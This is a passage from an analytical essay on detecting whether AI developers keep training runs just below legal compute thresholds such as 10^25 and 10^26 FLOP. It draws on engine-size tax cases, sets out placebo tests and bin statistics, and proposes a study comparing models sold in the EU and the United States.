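If a legal threshold causes bunching, there should be no comparable bunching at similar numbers that have no legal effect. One-litre engines do poorly on this test, because Kia and Hyundai both built 999 cc engines when Korea's limit for light cars was still 800 cc. Makers evidently like one-litre engines for other reasons, so part of any bunching at 999 cc in Brazil may be heaping, the tendency to cluster at round numbers. The kei limits of 550 and 660 cc are less natural sizes to choose, so bunching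 just below them is less likely to be a coincidence.

A placebo for 50 cc is hard to find because so many countries use that limit. A researcher could instead look at 80 and 100 cc in countries where those numbers have no legal effect. If engines bunch at 79 and 99 cc there too, makers may like to stop just short of a round number.

For training runs, 10^24 FLOP could serve as a placebo threshold, since none of the main AI laws uses it. Actual compute totals should rarely heap at powers of ten, because developers choose round numbers of parameters and tokens rather than round totals. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. Published figures are more likely to heap, as with the 10^25 FLOP that Inflection gave for Inflection-2.

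The number 10^26 has also become a label for a generation of models. In early 2025, when neither Biden's order nor California's law was in force, Anthropic used it that way in the message about Claude 3.7 Sonnet that Willison published. A developer that wanted the prestige of the label would aim slightly above 10^26, which would hide bunching below it.

### Firms that the rule binds

A rule should cause bunching only among firms that would gain from staying below the threshold. Under the US Gas Guzzler Tax, for example, taxed cars bunched at the tax's steps, but exempt light trucks did not. One engine example is Hyundai's Atos, which stayed under 800 cc only in its Korean version.

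In California, large developers that have never crossed 10^26 have the most to gain from staying below it, but there are probably too few of them for a statistical test. Comparing models sold in the EU with models sold only elsewhere is more promising.

It would be wrong to divide the models by where their developers are headquartered. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) records that Claude Opus 5 went on the EU market on 23 July 2026, so the European rules cover a model from an American company. Kumar and Manning note that neither the EU nor the United States would apply its rules to models that developers train and offer only in other places, such as China. Chinese developers have had less access to advanced chips, which may keep their runs small. But a chip shortage gives them no reason to stop just below 10^25, so their runs are still a useful comparison.

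A developer that the rule binds might also make up for a smaller training run in ways the rule does not count. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing thresholds covers inference, the computation a model performs each time someone uses it. It cites a list by Pistillo and Villalobos of four ways to reach frontier capabilities below a training threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller model
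- reusing components of existing models
- expanding an existing model
- spending unusually large amounts of compute on inference

The EU's counting rules limit the second and third, but developers can still make heavy use of inference. If they were avoiding the threshold, models just below it should rely on inference more than models of the same size from developers the rule doesn't cover. This would be only supporting evidence, because customers also pay for longer reasoning.

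### Records of intent

Documents can show directly what a histogram can only suggest, as they did for Ford's one-litre Escort and Honda's low-power mopeds.

No comparable record is known for a training run. Anthropic's remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows that the company knew how its model compared with 10^26 FLOP, but not that it aimed to stay below that figure. Better evidence would be a plan for a run of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP that the developer cut to 9.5 × 10^24 after taking legal advice, with no change in its chips or budget. The EU expects developers to estimate compute before pretraining begins, so some plans of this kind should be on file. Such a document would prove a single case, but a researcher would still need the distribution of run sizes to know how common the practice was.

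Records could also show reasons for restraint unrelated to a threshold. In backslashN's thread, Nesov mentions a pretraining run that Anthropic has voluntarily delayed until January 2027 and guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. During the delay, there is one fewer model far above 10^26 FLOP.

Voluntary limits could also produce a cluster. Kaplan says that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Developers with similar methods need similar amounts of compute to reach a given loss, so their totals might cluster around one value. If that value were near 10^26, the cluster would look as though the law had caused it.

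### Thresholds drawn around existing products

The coincidence that is hardest to rule out arises because lawmakers often choose a threshold by looking at what is already on the market. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), following Heim and Koessler, classifies compute thresholds by their distance from the largest models of the time, with 10^26 above the frontier, 10^25 at the frontier and 10^24 below it. Any threshold chosen this way will have products nearby from the start.

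| Rule | What existed when the rule began | Could lawmakers have drawn the line around it? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's 50 cc moped limit, 1971 | 49 cc engines that Japanese makers built for their home market | Yes |
| India's surcharge above 350 cc, 2017 | Royal Enfield's 346 cc engine | Yes |
| Korea's 1,000 cc light-car limit, 2008 | Kia's 999 cc Morning | Yes |
| Brazil's one-litre tax class, 1990 | Almost no one-litre cars on sale | No |
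| Japan's 660 cc kei limit, 1990 | Kei engines of about 550 cc | No |
| US threshold of 10^26, 2023 | Largest model of the year at about 5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| EU guideline of 10^23, 2025 | Small commercial models at 0.75 to 6.5 × 10^23 | Yes, and the Commission said so |

Brazil and the kei cars are the strongest engine cases for strategic bunching, because the products came after the limit. To test for it in the oldest 50 cc classes, a researcher would need a list of the small engines on sale before the first 50 cc law.

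AI adds growth to the problem. Kumar and Manning studied how developers divided their training compute among models of different sizes from 2017 to 2023, mostly before any compute threshold existed. Models in one size range took about ten times as much compute in total as models a tenth of their size. Since each of them also took ten times as much, the number of models in the two ranges must have been about the same. In their notation, the share of compute that goes to models up to size m, when the largest has size M, is

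F(m) = (m/M)^k

with k between 0.9 and 1.1. The number of models per factor of ten is then proportional to m^(k − 1), which is constant if k is 1. Below the frontier, in other words, models are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The database contains only notable models, so it probably undercounts the smallest ones.

Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. If these were spread evenly across that range, about seven would lie within a factor of three below any threshold in it, without any developer aiming for it. A chart of recent models could therefore show many "just under" a legal threshold only because the threshold falls where developers train many models.

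If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, there would be no peak just below 10^26. As many would fall between 6 and 7.5 × 10^25 as between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26, since both ranges cover a factor of 1.25. At fourfold growth a year, the largest run passes through a range that wide in about two months. If models were still crowded between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 a year after the largest run had passed that range, growth would not explain the crowding. Waiting would not provide a similar test for engines, because their sizes do not grow steadily in this way.

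Spending figures can't show how large a run a developer would have preferred. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts that spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A budget that size would allow larger runs, but Kumar and Manning assume that only 40 percent of the industry's AI compute went to training released models in 2025 and 2026.

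### How many models a test would need

Suppose that a researcher has 40 models spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of ten or one "decade". The researcher divides the decade into ten equal bins. The one just below the EU threshold runs from 7.9 × 10^24 to 10^25 and should hold four models if nobody bunches. The chance of finding n or more there is

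P(X ≥ n) = Σ C(40, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(40 − i), added up from i = n to 40

where C(40, i) is the number of ways to choose i models out of 40. The result is 4.2 percent for eight or more models and 1.5 percent for nine or more. If the total number of models also varies by chance, the second figure rises to about 2 percent. The researcher would therefore need about nine models in the bin, more than twice the expected number, to have good evidence of a pile-up.

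The researcher must also choose the bin in advance. The chance that at least one of the ten bins holds nine or more models is about one in seven, so a researcher who picks the tallest bar and then looks for a law to match it will often be misled.

With exact figures the test works fairly well. If seven of the 40 developers had placed their runs in the bin, it would contain nine or more models about 86 percent of the time. Errors in the figures quickly ruin it. Suppose that ten further developers all stopped 0.03 decades below the threshold, at 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and that the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3 decades, or about a factor of two. An estimate falls in the right bin only if its error is between −0.07 and +0.03 decades. The probability is

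Φ(0.03/0.3) − Φ(−0.07/0.3) = 0.540 − 0.408 = 0.132

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. The ten models therefore add only 1.3 to the bin on average, and the other 8.7 land elsewhere, many of them above the threshold.

| Quality of the figures | Standard deviation in decades | Models added to the bin by the ten | Chance of finding nine or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 10 | 100% |
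| Usually accurate to within 30 percent | 0.06 | 5.7 | 68% |
| Typically wrong by a factor of two | 0.3 | 1.3 | 8% |
| Estimates from benchmark scores | 0.43 | 0.9 | 5% |

These calculations assume that models outside the decade have the same even spread. The last row converts Epoch AI's average error of a factor of 2.2 into a standard deviation. With estimates of the quality in the third row, raising the expected count to nine would take about 38 bunched models, almost as many as the whole original sample.

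A wider bin does not solve the problem. A bin 0.6 decades wide, centred on the ten models, would catch about seven of their estimates, but it would also hold 24 other models. Chance would produce an excess of seven about one time in ten.

The calculation also treats each model as a separate decision. Nesov believes that OpenAI and Anthropic often continue pretraining an existing model and release the result under a new number. For example, he guesses that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. Five releases from one pretraining run are closer to one observation than to five. A researcher should therefore count runs, and 40 releases may not be enough.

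### The design of a decisive study

With exact, audited totals, researchers could use narrow bins and see even a small gap above a threshold. Auditors could also check whether a developer had shrunk a run or only counted it differently, a distinction that the tax records in Delhi could not show. If auditors also collected the estimates developers made before training, researchers could see which runs had shrunk and by how much.

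Public documents still fall far short of this. The EU's form for training-data summaries, which Anthropic filled in for Claude Opus 5, requires only broad ranges, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. California's law gives government bodies some power to verify companies' risk disclosures, according to Ziosi. The state has also created a certification scheme for independent AI auditors, but its registry does not have to be fully operating until January 2029, as de Boer reports in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

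With good figures, the best study would examine 10^25 and 10^26 together and divide models by where their developers sell them. If developers bunch because of the law, each threshold should matter only in its own market:

| Where the developer sells the model | Just below 10^25 | Just below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| EU but not the United States | Pile-up | None |
| United States but not the EU | None | Pile-up |
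| Both | Pile-up | Pile-up |
| Neither | None | None |

Each threshold then serves as a placebo for the other. A preference for powers of ten would produce pile-ups in every cell of the table. The thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so the frontier cannot be at both at once, and growth cannot explain two sharp pile-ups in the same year. A chip shortage would make some groups' runs smaller but would not cluster them just below either threshold. Two pile-ups are also much less likely than one to be an accident. With a separate sample of 40 models around each threshold, chance would put nine or more just below the threshold in both samples in only about one in 4,000 studies.

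Among models sold in the United States, a single number can summarise the comparison:

D = (E₂₅ − N₂₅) − (E₂₆ − N₂₆)

E is the percentage of EU-sold models in the surrounding tenfold range of compute that lie in the bin just below a threshold, N is the same percentage for models not sold in the EU, and the subscripts stand for the thresholds 10^25 and 10^26. If E and N are 22 and 12 at the lower threshold and 13 and 12 at the upper one, D is (22 − 12) − (13 − 12) = 9 percentage points. The subtraction removes any general preference for powers of ten, as well as any difference between the groups that is the same at both thresholds. D should be close to zero if the European rule has no effect.

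A new law could strengthen the evidence further. The draft federal bill that 24/7 Wall St. reported on in October 2026 would set a US threshold at 10^25. American developers that do not sell in Europe should then start bunching just below it, if they meet the bill's other conditions. If the law also replaced the state thresholds, bunching at 10^26 should fade, as it did in Delhi after each repeal.

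The small number of models should soon be less of an obstacle. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26, which leaves about 84 between the two thresholds. An excess of about seven models among 84 would be as convincing as an excess of five among 40. But the comparison groups will remain small because most leading developers want to sell in both markets.

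The European Commission could start looking for bunching before the auditors do. With compute figures accurate to within 30 percent, it would detect ten tightly bunched models about two times in three. But it receives notifications only for models above 10^25 FLOP, so it would have to ask developers for the training compute of models just below that threshold.
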